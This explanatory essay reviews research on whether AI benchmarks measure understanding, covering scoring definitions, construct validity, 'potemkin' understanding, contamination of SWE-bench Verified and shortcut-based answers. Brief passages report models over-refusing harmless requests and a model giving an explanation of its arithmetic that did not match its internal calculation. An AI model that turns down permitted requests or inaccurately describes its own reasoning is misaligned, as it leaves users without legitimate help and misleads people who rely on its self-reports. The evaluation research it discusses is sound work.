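A student who slips in a long calculation loses a mark, and so does one who names a cell that isn't in the table, but most teachers would worry more about the second student. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) make the difference between these errors part of a definition of understanding that they apply to both people and machines.

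They begin with a scope, a set of questions with a probability for each. The scope for a tenth-grader who "understands arithmetic" differs from that for a prize-winning mathematician. A scope should also include natural rewordings of every question. A scoring rule then gives each answer a value from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 counts as ridiculous. "I don't know" is allowed, though it may be ridiculous as a reply to 1 + 1 and excellent as a reply to an unsolved problem.

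A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

- Its average score reaches a passing grade, for example 0.7.
- Its probability of giving a ridiculous answer stays below a tiny limit.

One way to set the limit is to require a 95% chance that the system answers 100 questions without saying anything ridiculous. This allows about one ridiculous answer per 2,000 questions.

Nobody can ask every question in an interesting scope, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate what a random sample can establish. Their test has three possible results: the system understands, it doesn't, or the examiner needs more questions. Suppose a system averages 0.9 on 100 questions. At 95% confidence, it passes if the passing grade is below 0.81 and fails if the grade is above 0.96. For any grade in between, the examiner needs more questions. With the same average on 10,000 questions, the inconclusive range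 narrows to between 0.892 and 0.908.

The limit on ridiculous answers, about 0.05%, is much harder to check. The table shows the highest rate of ridiculous answers that is still plausible after a given number of questions.

| Questions asked | No ridiculous answers | Three ridiculous answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.094% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.009% |

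Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest about 1,000 questions to check the average and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. If a person has to judge the answers at $10 each, the larger test costs $100,000, and the company would have to repeat it for every new version of the model.

By their formula, the invented model's score of 92 passes comfortably at 0.75. But if none of its eight wrong answers was ridiculous, the exam shows only that it gives ridiculous answers less than about 3% of the time. A shop that asks it one question a day could still get one every five weeks.

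Explanations can reduce the number of questions an examiner needs to ask. If a model gives the exact procedure it used, such as a short program that multiplies numbers, the examiner can check the procedure and credit the model with every question the procedure covers. In one example, half the scope is multiplication and half is literature. Once the model has given its multiplication procedure, the examiner needs to ask only about literature, and the uncertainty about the whole scope halves. This assumes that the model used the procedure and would use it every time. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match its internal calculation, which is a good reason to doubt the first assumption. A company can avoid the problem by running the program directly and selling it together with the model.

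Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that 2024 language models met their criterion only in narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities. Newer models might do better, and anyone can test this with enough questions.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham also hold that understanding is nothing more than giving good answers across the scope. On that view, an imitator that answered well across the whole scope would understand. This is easier to accept if the scope includes the altered games, because a program that copies textbook solutions would then fail. So whether a system counts as understanding depends heavily on the choice of scope, which they take as given. They do warn that examiners may leave out questions that seem too obvious to ask. For example, a lecturer might never ask whether a player can choose the other player's strategy, because every student knows the answer.

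### What kind of ability the score measures

Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of ability is already relying on a theory of what that ability is. Most evaluators never state their theory. Jo and Wilson describe five that researchers developed for testing people, and each gives 92 a different meaning:

| Theory | What the ability is | What to make of the 92 |
|---|---|---|
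| **Classical test theory** | The score a candidate would average over many equivalent tests | It is an estimate of that average, with some random error |
| **Item response theory** | A hidden level that, together with a question's difficulty, sets the chance of a right answer | Its value depends on which questions the model got right, because some questions separate strong candidates from weak ones better |
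| **Cognitive diagnostic models** | A list of skills, each present or absent | If all eight errors were on mixed strategies, the model probably lacks that skill |
| **Bayesian network models** | Skills that depend on one another | The model may fail on mixed strategies because it is weak at probability |
| **Response time models** | Speed as well as accuracy | It is incomplete without the time the model took |

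Nearly all published benchmark results rely on the first theory, which treats every question as equally informative. The calculation about imitators fits the third, cognitive diagnostic modeling. In a cognitive diagnostic model, a candidate who has the skills for a question still gets it wrong with some "slip" probability, and one who lacks them gets it right with some "guess" probability. In the example, the slip probability was 5% and the guess probability was 85% or 92%. Few students could guess that well, but an AI model trained on thousands of solved games might.

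Jo and Wilson tried four of the theories on seven small open-source models, using eight language tasks with several wordings of each question. The first two theories usually ranked the models the same way. But one model had equal accuracy on two tasks and got a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. The skill-based theories gave more sharply different results. The models did badly at recommending films, and under one theory this could only be explained as poor social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson applied a theory that included world knowledge as a separate skill to the same answers, the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly.

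They also think that all five theories need changing before they suit machines. The theories treat a person's mistakes as random, so that they average out over a long exam. A model's results can shift in a regular way with the wording of the question, the model's settings or the earlier conversation. For one question, Jo and Wilson write the result as

result = ability + shift from wording + shift from settings + shift from context + random error.

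A longer exam averages out random error, but not the shifts in score caused by how the questions are worded. To average those out, the examiner has to ask each question in several ways, and even then nobody can be sure that the chosen wordings are typical.

Some developers would say they don't need a theory because they use benchmarks only for quick comparisons. Jo and Wilson accept that use but point out that people repeat the scores elsewhere as evidence of what AI can do. This distinction seems right. An engineer can compare two averages to see whether a new version outperforms the last, but a company that advertises that its system has "mastered" a concept needs a theory, because it is making a claim about an ability. Jo and Wilson don't say which theory is correct, but they ask evaluators to state what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve and which conditions they varied,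 and to check whether another plausible theory would change the conclusion.

### Whether the test measures the concept it names

A company with a clear theory might still have written a bad exam. If every question included a long story, the exam might mainly test reading. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for qualities such as personality traits, which nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height.

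In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) explains two checks on whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. The first is convergent validity: if two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. The second is discriminant validity: scores on the two mathematics benchmarks should agree more closely with each other than with scores on, say, a geography benchmark. If scores on a mathematics benchmark predict geography scores as well as they predict other mathematics scores, we have no evidence that the benchmark measures anything specifically mathematical.

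The invented company would find convergence if models did about as well on games described in prose as on the same sort of games shown in tables. It could check discrimination by comparing scores on the exam with scores on a test of French grammar.

Few benchmark developers report such checks. Bean and colleagues started with more than 46,000 papers from six major conferences up to 2024, and selected those that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Among the resulting 445:

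- 78.2% defined the ability they meant to test, although reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested.
- 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity.
- 35.2% compared the results with other benchmarks of similar abilities.
- 32.4% compared models with people.
- 16.0% used any estimate of uncertainty or statistical test to compare results.

"Some evidence" was a generous category that could include an author's suggestion that the design captured what users want. Agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was also only moderate. But the last figure leaves little room for interpretation, and it shows that most developers didn't do even the sort of sampling calculation described at the start of this section.

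#### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on a large scale. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks by the concept each claimed to measure. Seventeen covered abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety topics such as bias and refusing harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four on which the answer format had distorted the rankings.

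For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated how similarly the two ranked the models, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (same order). Benchmarks for the same ability generally produced similar rankings, but the rankings from reasoning benchmarks were often as close to those from knowledge benchmarks as to one another. Of the four abilities, only summarisation had benchmarks that ranked the models distinctly differently from the rest.

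The answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest, once using a single ability score per model for both benchmarks in a pair and once using a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores improved the predictions very little when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge, and no more than they did for two reasoning benchmarks.

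Among safety benchmarks, by contrast, rankings on two bias benchmarks or two refusal benchmarks were often unrelated or even opposed. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" may cover several things that need not be correlated.

The check can also suggest that a new benchmark measures something different, as it did for over-refusal benchmarks. Researchers created these to catch models that turn down harmless requests, which ordinary refusal benchmarks can't do. Models that ranked high on refusal tended to rank low on over-refusal, and separate ability scores were more useful for this combination of benchmarks than for any other.

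BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, did worse. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced about men or because it reasons badly. Rankings of models by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model. If it improves, the model may have become better at reasoning but no less prejudiced.

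Benchmarks also tended to rank models alike when they scored answers in the same way, such as by multiple choice or with another language model as the judge. A shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. If the company writes a second exam to check its first, it should change the format, since two multiple-choice exams could agree because both reward skill at multiple choice.

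### Why scores rise and fall together

Kearns used results for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from spotting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. The average correlation between the models' rankings on different tasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that involve looking up details in lists. The lowest, 0.11, was between judging statements about sport and solving a puzzle about who is lying.

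Earlier studies that Kearns describes found the same pattern in other collections. Burnell and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.56 across 29 models, and Ilić and Gignac reported 0.73 across 591 models. Ilić and Gignac also found that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. They called it "artificial general ability", after the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

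A common factor is a single hidden number for each model that helps predict all its scores. In the simplest version, a model's score on a task is *L* × *f* + *e*, where *f* is the model's value on the factor, *L* is how strongly the task depends on that factor and *e* is everything else. Kearns allowed for five factors, and in his standard analysis one of them accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Models with more parameters (adjustable values) tended to have higher values on that factor. Once he accounted for how well size alone predicted each score, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

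He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. His preferred analysis includes size and replaces straight lines with S-shaped curves, since no score can rise above 100%. It found three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. But much the same three appeared when he used the curves and left size out. That suggests the dominant factor resulted at least partly from using straight lines, and a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. Size probably explains much of the general factor, but not all of it.

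Rankings could also be misleading when the models differ greatly in size. Among children aged 5 to 15, those who run faster tend to know more words, because both improve with age, but a vocabulary test still measures vocabulary. Desai and colleagues tested open models ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Their results show that a high rank on a reasoning benchmark, among models this varied, is weak evidence of anything specific to reasoning, but they don't prove that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure the same thing.

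The same applies to the exam on Nash equilibrium, since a generally strong model would be expected to do well on most exams. If the invented model scores 92 and also does well in geography and French, the company has some evidence that the model is generally strong, but much less that it grasps game theory in particular. To look for evidence of that grasp, the company could compare models that are equally good at everything else and see whether those with higher exam scores also do better on games described in prose.

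A common factor can't show that a model has a particular concept, because it describes differences between models. If every model fails the eight questions on mixed strategies, those questions don't separate the models, so they have no effect on the correlations or the factor. Scores on the exam could then correlate perfectly with scores on every other test of game theory even if no model could solve matching pennies.

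French grammar is also too easy a comparison, because nobody would confuse it with game theory. A harder check would use a concept that people do confuse with Nash equilibrium, such as the outcome with the highest total profit. In some games both are in the same cell, so a model that looked for the highest total profit would still get full marks. A high score can show which concept a model is using only if the exam includes many games where the two outcomes differ, like the pricing game between the two shops.

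## Check whether tests made for people work on machines

A lecturer knows to check whether a student confuses Nash equilibrium with the outcome that has the highest total profit because she has seen students make that mistake. Nobody has comparable experience with language models' mistakes, so a confused model might pass an exam that every confused student would fail. Mancoridis and colleagues formalized this concern and tried to measure how often models pass despite being confused.

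### Why a few questions are enough for people

The argument starts with all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function that classifies each string as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0). Only one interpretation, *c*, is correct. *H* is the set of interpretations that people can have, including their misunderstandings, and *M* is the set that language models can have.

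Suppose *H* contains only the first three interpretations in the table below, and a model has the fourth. Each of the three columns contains a true claim that a particular outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

| Interpretation of "equilibrium" | Two shops, pricing game: both charge the low price | Two shops, every payoff is 1: both charge the low price | Two airlines, same payoffs as the pricing game: both charge the low price |
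|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: nobody gains by switching alone** | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| **The highest total profit** | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| **Everyone would lose by switching alone** | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| **Correct for shops, wrong for airlines** | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

A keystone set is a minimal set of strings such that *c* is the only interpretation in *H* that agrees with *c* on all of them. Here the two questions about shops form a keystone set. The pricing game exposes anyone who looks for the highest total profit, and the game where every payoff is 1 exposes anyone who thinks that switching must lower a player's payoff. If the examiner drops either question, one of those misunderstandings goes undetected.

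This works for people because their interpretations are in *H*, and every wrong interpretation in *H* fails at least one of the two questions. A student who answers both correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation, so the examiner can trust her on games that were not in the exam.

The same reasoning works for a model if its interpretation is also in *H*. The model in the last row has an interpretation that no person has. It answers both shop questions correctly but gets the airline question wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors, and they call the airline question a potemkin.

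They state that keystone sets are valid tests of models if *M* and *H* are the same. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. If models had only some of the human misunderstandings, the test would still catch them all. It can work even when models have misunderstandings that people don't. For example, the airline question and the game where every payoff is 1 also make up a keystone set for people, and that set catches the model in the last row. The test only needs every wrong interpretation in *M* to fail at least one of the chosen questions. So evidence that models make strange mistakes doesn't invalidate an exam unless a model can make some of those mistakes and still pass.

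The argument also doesn't account for occasional slips. An economist who misreads one payoff table in a thousand disagrees with *c* on that table, but nobody would say she misunderstands Nash equilibrium. An interpretation describes her competence, but an experimenter can observe only her performance, which includes such slips.

### Models that can define a concept and not use it

For their first experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each of these 32 concepts, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, because we normally trust someone who can define a haiku to know what a haiku is. They then gave the models three kinds of task:

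- **Classify.** The model says whether an example is an instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory.
- **Generate.** The model produces an instance that meets extra conditions, such as a game with a pure-strategy equilibrium in which no payoff appears twice.
- **Edit.** The model changes an example so that it becomes an instance of the concept, or stops being one.

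The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. Where a model could get half the questions right by guessing, the researchers doubled the error rate, so that 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than guessing. Of the three tasks, this applies only to classification:

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
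| **Classify** | 0.55 | about 28% |
| **Generate** | 0.40 | 40% |
| **Edit** | 0.40 | 40% |

So a rate of 0.55 means that the models got nearly three quarters of the classification questions right, not fewer than half. Doubling the error rate is a reasonable way to show how far a model is from guessing, but it makes classification look like the models' worst task when it was the one with the fewest errors.

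In game theory, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, misclassified about 9% of the examples, while Qwen2-VL misclassified about 27%. When asked to generate games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed about two times in nine, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time. But each model had only one attempt per concept, so the failure rates for generation rest on at most nine games per model. A model might also produce a good equilibrium and fail because it used the same payoff twice, which has little to do with understanding equilibrium.

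Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a single definition is a very short test, and that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen her use it a few times. They therefore simulated longer keystone sets, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and checked whether the models that passed would classify ten more correctly. Lengthening the sets helped only a little.

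That result is weaker than it looks. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time, so few models could have done well on this measure. More importantly, a keystone set works because each question detects a particular misunderstanding. Adding ordinary examples makes the exam longer but may not detect other misunderstandings.

### Models that disagree with themselves

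A model that makes mistakes may have a wrong but stable idea of the concept, like a person who gives every haiku an extra syllable, or it may have no stable idea. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own answers and asked whether each one was an example of the concept.

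The incoherence score is also double the rate at which models contradicted themselves. The overall score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself 52% of the time, for a score of 1.04, which is slightly worse than chance.

The researchers conclude that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. This is convincing for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it can't fully explain the models' errors. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2% of the time and still misclassified about 24% of the benchmark's examples. It may have had stable misunderstandings, like the person with the wrong idea of a haiku, who would pass this test by writing a poem with too many syllables and then approving it. Or it may have written itself easy examples.

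### Is 0.62 a lower bound?

The last experiment uses no human markers. It starts with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. When a model answers one correctly, it writes and answers five more questions about the same concept. It also writes a second version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then marks both versions. It should approve the original and reject the altered one, and any other verdict counts as a potemkin.

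The overall rate was 0.62, again after doubling, so about 31% of the verdicts were unexpected. Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the true rate. A model that rejects its own answer misunderstood the concept either when it answered, if the answer was wrong, or when it marked the answer, if the answer was right. The procedure misses other misunderstandings because a model may approve a wrong answer.

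This seems right about a single rejected answer if the question was clear and the mistake was about the concept, but neither is guaranteed. Under the marking instructions, the model should approve an answer only if both the answer and its reasoning are completely correct, so it might reject a right answer over a missing step or an arithmetic mistake.

There is a bigger problem with the number itself. If a model marks as many original answers as altered ones, its doubled error rate is the share of original answers it rejects plus the share of altered answers it approves. Three very different models could therefore get the same score:

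| Imaginary model | Original answers that are wrong | Original answers it rejects | Altered answers it approves | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers badly, marks perfectly** | 62% | 62% | 0% | 0.62 |
| **Answers perfectly, overlooks subtle errors** | 0% | 0% | 62% | 0.62 |
| **Answers perfectly, marks too strictly** | 0% | 62% | 0% | 0.62 |

Two of these models never give a wrong answer, so 0.62 can't be a lower bound on how often models answer wrongly. We can only conclude that something went wrong in at least 31% of cases, when the model answered, altered the answer or marked the result. Doubling that figure doesn't make 62% a minimum. o3-mini almost never contradicted itself in the incoherence test but scored 0.66 here, perhaps just because it is bad at spotting subtle errors or marks too strictly.

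### What people would have scored

Mancoridis and colleagues never gave their tasks to people. They say the tasks were not too hard, and they show mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they picked those examples to illustrate the point. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes the lack of human testing one of its main objections, although its author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The post also points out that students memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without understanding much. Physics teachers use the Force Concept Inventory to identify such students.

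The post also mocks the source of the psychological bias examples, which was 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists hired through a freelancing site judged which biases the writers showed. Three psychologists judged each case and the majority won, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the one who was outvoted. This way of judging does seem to matter. Averaged over the seven models, the classification error rate was about 35% for psychological biases and 21% for game theory, where a calculation can settle the answer. But 21% is still high for models that had almost always defined the concepts correctly.

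The post's other complaint is that doubling the error rates inflates them. Its corrected table halves all three columns, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the first. The table therefore gives overall error rates of 28%, 20% and 20%, when the correct rates are 28%, 40% and 40%. Its figures for generating and editing are half what they should be. The detailed results confirm that the rates for generating were not doubled. Gemini 2.0 Flash has an error rate of 1.00 for generating games, with no variation between answers, so it must have failed every time. If that figure had been doubled, the model would have failed half the time and its answers would have varied.

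The lack of a human comparison is a much better objection, because some of the tasks are hard. One is to construct a game in which a player chooses her first action with a given probability, say 30%, in equilibrium. Her opponent will only randomise if both of his actions earn him the same amount on average. We could give him 7 if both players choose their first action, 3 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. His first action then earns him 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 on average, and his second earns him 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. So *her* probability depends on *his* payoffs, which surprises many students. A complete answer must also include payoffs for her that make her willing to randomise. Plenty of people who can define a mixed-strategy equilibrium would get this wrong.

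If people who can define a concept also fail to apply it, the formal argument still holds, but the experiment doesn't support the researchers' claim. A definition is a keystone only if no person who misunderstands the concept can give it. If some can, it isn't a keystone, and the models' mistakes aren't potemkins as the researchers define them. The mistakes would show only that, for people and models alike, reciting a definition is poor evidence of being able to use it.

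The invented company could make the missing comparison by finding students who also scored about 92 on its exam and giving them and the model the same new tasks, such as building games to order and advising shops on prices. If the students got 95% of these right and the model got 60%, the exam would be a good test of students but a bad test of the model. If both got 60%, it would be a bad test of both. The company should also look at which tasks the students and the model failed, because equal scores can hide different misunderstandings.

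Some evidence already suggests that models and people fail differently. For example, GPT-5.2 repeatedly made a mistake about the drone that most students avoided. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), an unreviewed talk abstract, claims more broadly that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them all. We can infer very little from their error rates about a model on sale today. It is still an open question whether each new model can use the concepts it can define, and three later studies tried other ways to answer it.

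### A party game as a test

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?*, replaced the exam with a party game called Undercover. Six models play. Four, the civilians, get one word, such as "football", and the other two, the undercover players, get a related word, such as "basketball". Nobody knows which side they are on. The players take turns describing their word, then vote to eliminate someone. The civilians win if they eliminate both undercover players, and the undercover players win if they survive until the sides are equal in number.

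Suppose a player whose word is "basketball" hears the others mention feet. She should realise that she is probably undercover and say something true of both games, such as that two teams play it. To do that, she has to know what the two concepts share and where they differ. The benchmark, CK-Arena, has 529 word pairs, and the researchers can add more without writing new questions. In principle, the game could also pair "Nash equilibrium" with "highest total profit".

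Six models from different companies had similar results in the main test, winning 64–69% of their games as civilians and 27–36% as undercover players. A longer leaderboard ranked 18 models, with GPT-5 among the best. A model could win through clever tactics without knowing much about the words, so Xu and colleagues also forced models to follow fixed tactics. Qwen2.5-72b won 59% of its games when it could play freely, 47% when it always had to be vague, and 51% when it always had to be specific, so no simple trick explains its success. This doesn't fully separate knowledge from tactics, because a player who can choose when to be vague also has better tactics.

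The researchers also turned descriptions from the games into a quiz of 5,733 questions. Models that did well on the quiz also tended to win more games, with a rank correlation reported as 0.89 in one place and 0.87 in another. But the researchers seem to have compared only four models. Two random rankings of four models have a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six, so this is weak evidence that quiz scores and wins are related.

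Results also depended on the kind of word. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worst of the six models with nouns and best with verbs, where it won 68% of its games as a civilian and 73% as an undercover player. It is hard to tell from this whether it is good or bad at concepts in general.

People did poorly at the game because they often couldn't think of new and accurate things to say about a word, and the rules remove players who repeat others or say something false. Xu and colleagues kept only the matches in which people said they knew the words, but still describe the human score as a lower limit. Someone who watches football and basketball every weekend has surely mastered both concepts, yet might lose to a model that can list 50 facts about each. A test made for machines can fail on people, much as exams for people can fail on machines, because it rewards something that one group has in abundance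 and the other can do without.

### Knowing a theorem and using it

In mathematics, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, tested whether models could describe concepts they failed to apply. They used a Chinese algebra textbook, which they translated by hand so that models were less likely to have seen the questions. When GPT-4o got an exercise wrong because of a conceptual error, they asked it to describe the concept, and it usually did so accurately.

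One example uses the rational root theorem. The theorem says that if a fraction in lowest terms solves an equation with whole-number coefficients, the top of the fraction divides the constant term and the bottom divides the leading coefficient. For instance, 3/2 solves 2*x*² − 5*x* + 3 = 0, where 3 divides the constant term, 3, and 2 divides the leading coefficient, 2. GPT-4o could state the theorem correctly, but when a question swapped the top and bottom of the fraction, it answered as if they hadn't been swapped and got the question wrong. Gao and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so the example shows that the gap exists but not how large it is.

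The researchers also measured how stable the models' answers were. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model, wrote multiple-choice questions about the textbook's concepts, and GPT-4o removed the bad ones. The researchers shuffled the answer options three times and gave a model credit only if it answered the original question and all three shuffled versions correctly. Qwen2-Math-7B's score fell from 74.3% to 45.9%. They take this as strong evidence that models rely on shallow tricks.

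But getting four answers right is harder than getting one right, even for a model that ignores the order of the options. If the model had an independent 74.3% chance each time, it would get all four right only about 30% of the time. When the researchers used the model's most common answer over repeated attempts, which removes much of the randomness, its score fell only from 87% to 76%. The order still seems to matter, but the larger drop is partly due to chance. Two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, lost about 25 points even with repeated attempts, which is much better evidence that they relied on the order.

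Gao and colleagues then tried to close the gap by training. Practice on the questions raised Qwen2-Math-7B's score on 140 textbook exercises from 46.4% to 50.7%, and a more elaborate method raised it to 55.7%. In that method, when the model failed a question on every attempt, the researchers showed it the relevant concept, then trained it to reason the same way without the text. They gave it no such help in the final test. The gain from 46.4% to 55.7% is modest, at 13 exercises, but it suggests that models can learn to apply concepts better through training aimed at that skill.

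### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what she will do

A gap like this could mean that a model lacks an ability, or that it has the ability but fails to use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) investigates which is the case using tests of theory of mind, the capacity to work out what others believe, want or feel, and to predict their behaviour from it.

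The SimpleToM benchmark has 1,147 very short stories with three questions each. In one story, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy. The three questions are whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%.

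Llama-3.1-8B was almost always right about what people like Mary know, but it usually predicted that they would act as if they knew more:

| Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleToM | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| **With a reminder** | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| **With a reminder and brief training** | 99.8% | 69.7% | 33.7% |

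Without help, the model averaged 51.5%, about what guessing would produce, because it was nearly perfect at one thing and much worse than guessing at two others. A score of 28.9% is too low to come from guessing, so the model was repeatedly making the same mistake.

The reminder repeated the model's own answer about what Mary knows before the next question. It gave the model no new information about the story, but the share of correct predictions more than doubled. Saxena and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gu and colleagues in which a reminder raised GPT-4o's score from 49.5% to 82.8%. The brief training used one answered question about a similar story, and the researchers undid it before each new question.

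This is good evidence that the unaided score underestimated what the model could do. But the reminder also picked out the one fact that mattered, and knowing which fact matters is a large part of predicting what people will do. A score of 63% is also only moderately better than guessing. The model apparently had only part of the competence.

The reminder helped much less with judging whether Mary's action was reasonable, where accuracy stayed below 50%. Another model, GPT-oss-20B, always correctly identified what people like Mary were aware of, but judged their actions correctly only 3.1% of the time. An answered example from a similar story raised this to 26.8%, and one from a different kind of story raised it to 42.2%, which is still worse than guessing. But for Llama, an example from a similar story improved predictions to 66.0% while lowering accuracy on judgements from 26.2% to 14.0%.

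The gap is not universal either. On OpenToM, a benchmark of longer stories, the three models were at most 8.5 points better at recognising attitudes than at reasoning from what a character knew. On another benchmark, which follows characters through five scenes, one model was better at tracking how beliefs changed than at identifying them. All three models were fairly small, so larger ones may behave differently.

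Saxena and colleagues note that if a model improves with help, the ordinary test understated what it could achieve, but the help may have supplied part of the ability. If the model doesn't improve, another kind of help might still work. They recommend reporting recognition and application separately, along with how much each kind of help adds.

The company could easily do this for Nash equilibrium by asking the model for pricing advice, then asking again with the model's own definition placed before the question. Suppose 60% of the advice is sound without the definition and 90% is sound with it. The score without it then greatly understates how well the model can apply the concept, but a shopkeeper who types only her question will still get bad advice 40% of the time.

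## Rule out other ways of earning the score

A model could score 92 on the invented exam without having mastered the concept of equilibrium. It may have reproduced answers from its training data, which is called contamination. Or it may have used a shortcut, such as naming the bottom right cell in an exam where the equilibrium is usually there. New questions expose contamination, but to expose a shortcut the examiner has to change the feature the model relies on, which in this example is the equilibrium's position.

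### Questions seen in training

Language models learn from huge amounts of public text, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. The pricing game between the two shops is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example in game theory, and its solution appears on many web pages. A model that learned from those pages how to find equilibria learned the concept much as students do. But if it can answer a question only because it has seen that question before, its correct answer doesn't show that it learned the concept.

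In February 2026, OpenAI reported strong signs that models had seen problems from SWE-bench Verified during training. This widely used programming benchmark has 500 real problems from 12 public software projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which wasn't in the description. GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had added it.

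OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code. GPT-5 could see the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

The audit also found that many of the hidden tests were bad. OpenAI picked 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of these problems, or 82, had serious flaws:

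- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on one way of writing the repair. For example, one test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned, so many correct repairs failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description had left out.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI had chosen problems that were hard for models, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. A score above 84% would then be evidence of memory rather than skill. Bad tests also make contamination raise scores more, because a model that has memorized the original repair can reproduce the details the tests check for. OpenAI found evidence that models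 did better for this reason, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

The audit shows that models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores. To estimate that, an examiner needs new questions that are equally hard. Suppose the invented model scores 92 on the old exam and 70 on 100 new questions. Luck would almost never produce such a gap. If it scores 84 on the new questions, the evidence that seeing problems beforehand raised its score is much weaker, because a model that was equally good at both exams would show a gap of 8 points or more about one time in ten. The company should also give both exams to students. If their scores drop 22 points too, the new exam is harder.

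### Right answers from the wrong feature

*Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (Odouard and Mitchell, 2022) describes an extreme case of a shortcut. RAVEN is a collection of picture puzzles based on an IQ test. Each shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing shape from eight options. Each wrong option was an altered copy of the right one, so the right answer was usually the option that had most in common with the others. Networks that saw only the options got more than 90% right, while people who saw the whole puzzle averaged 84%.

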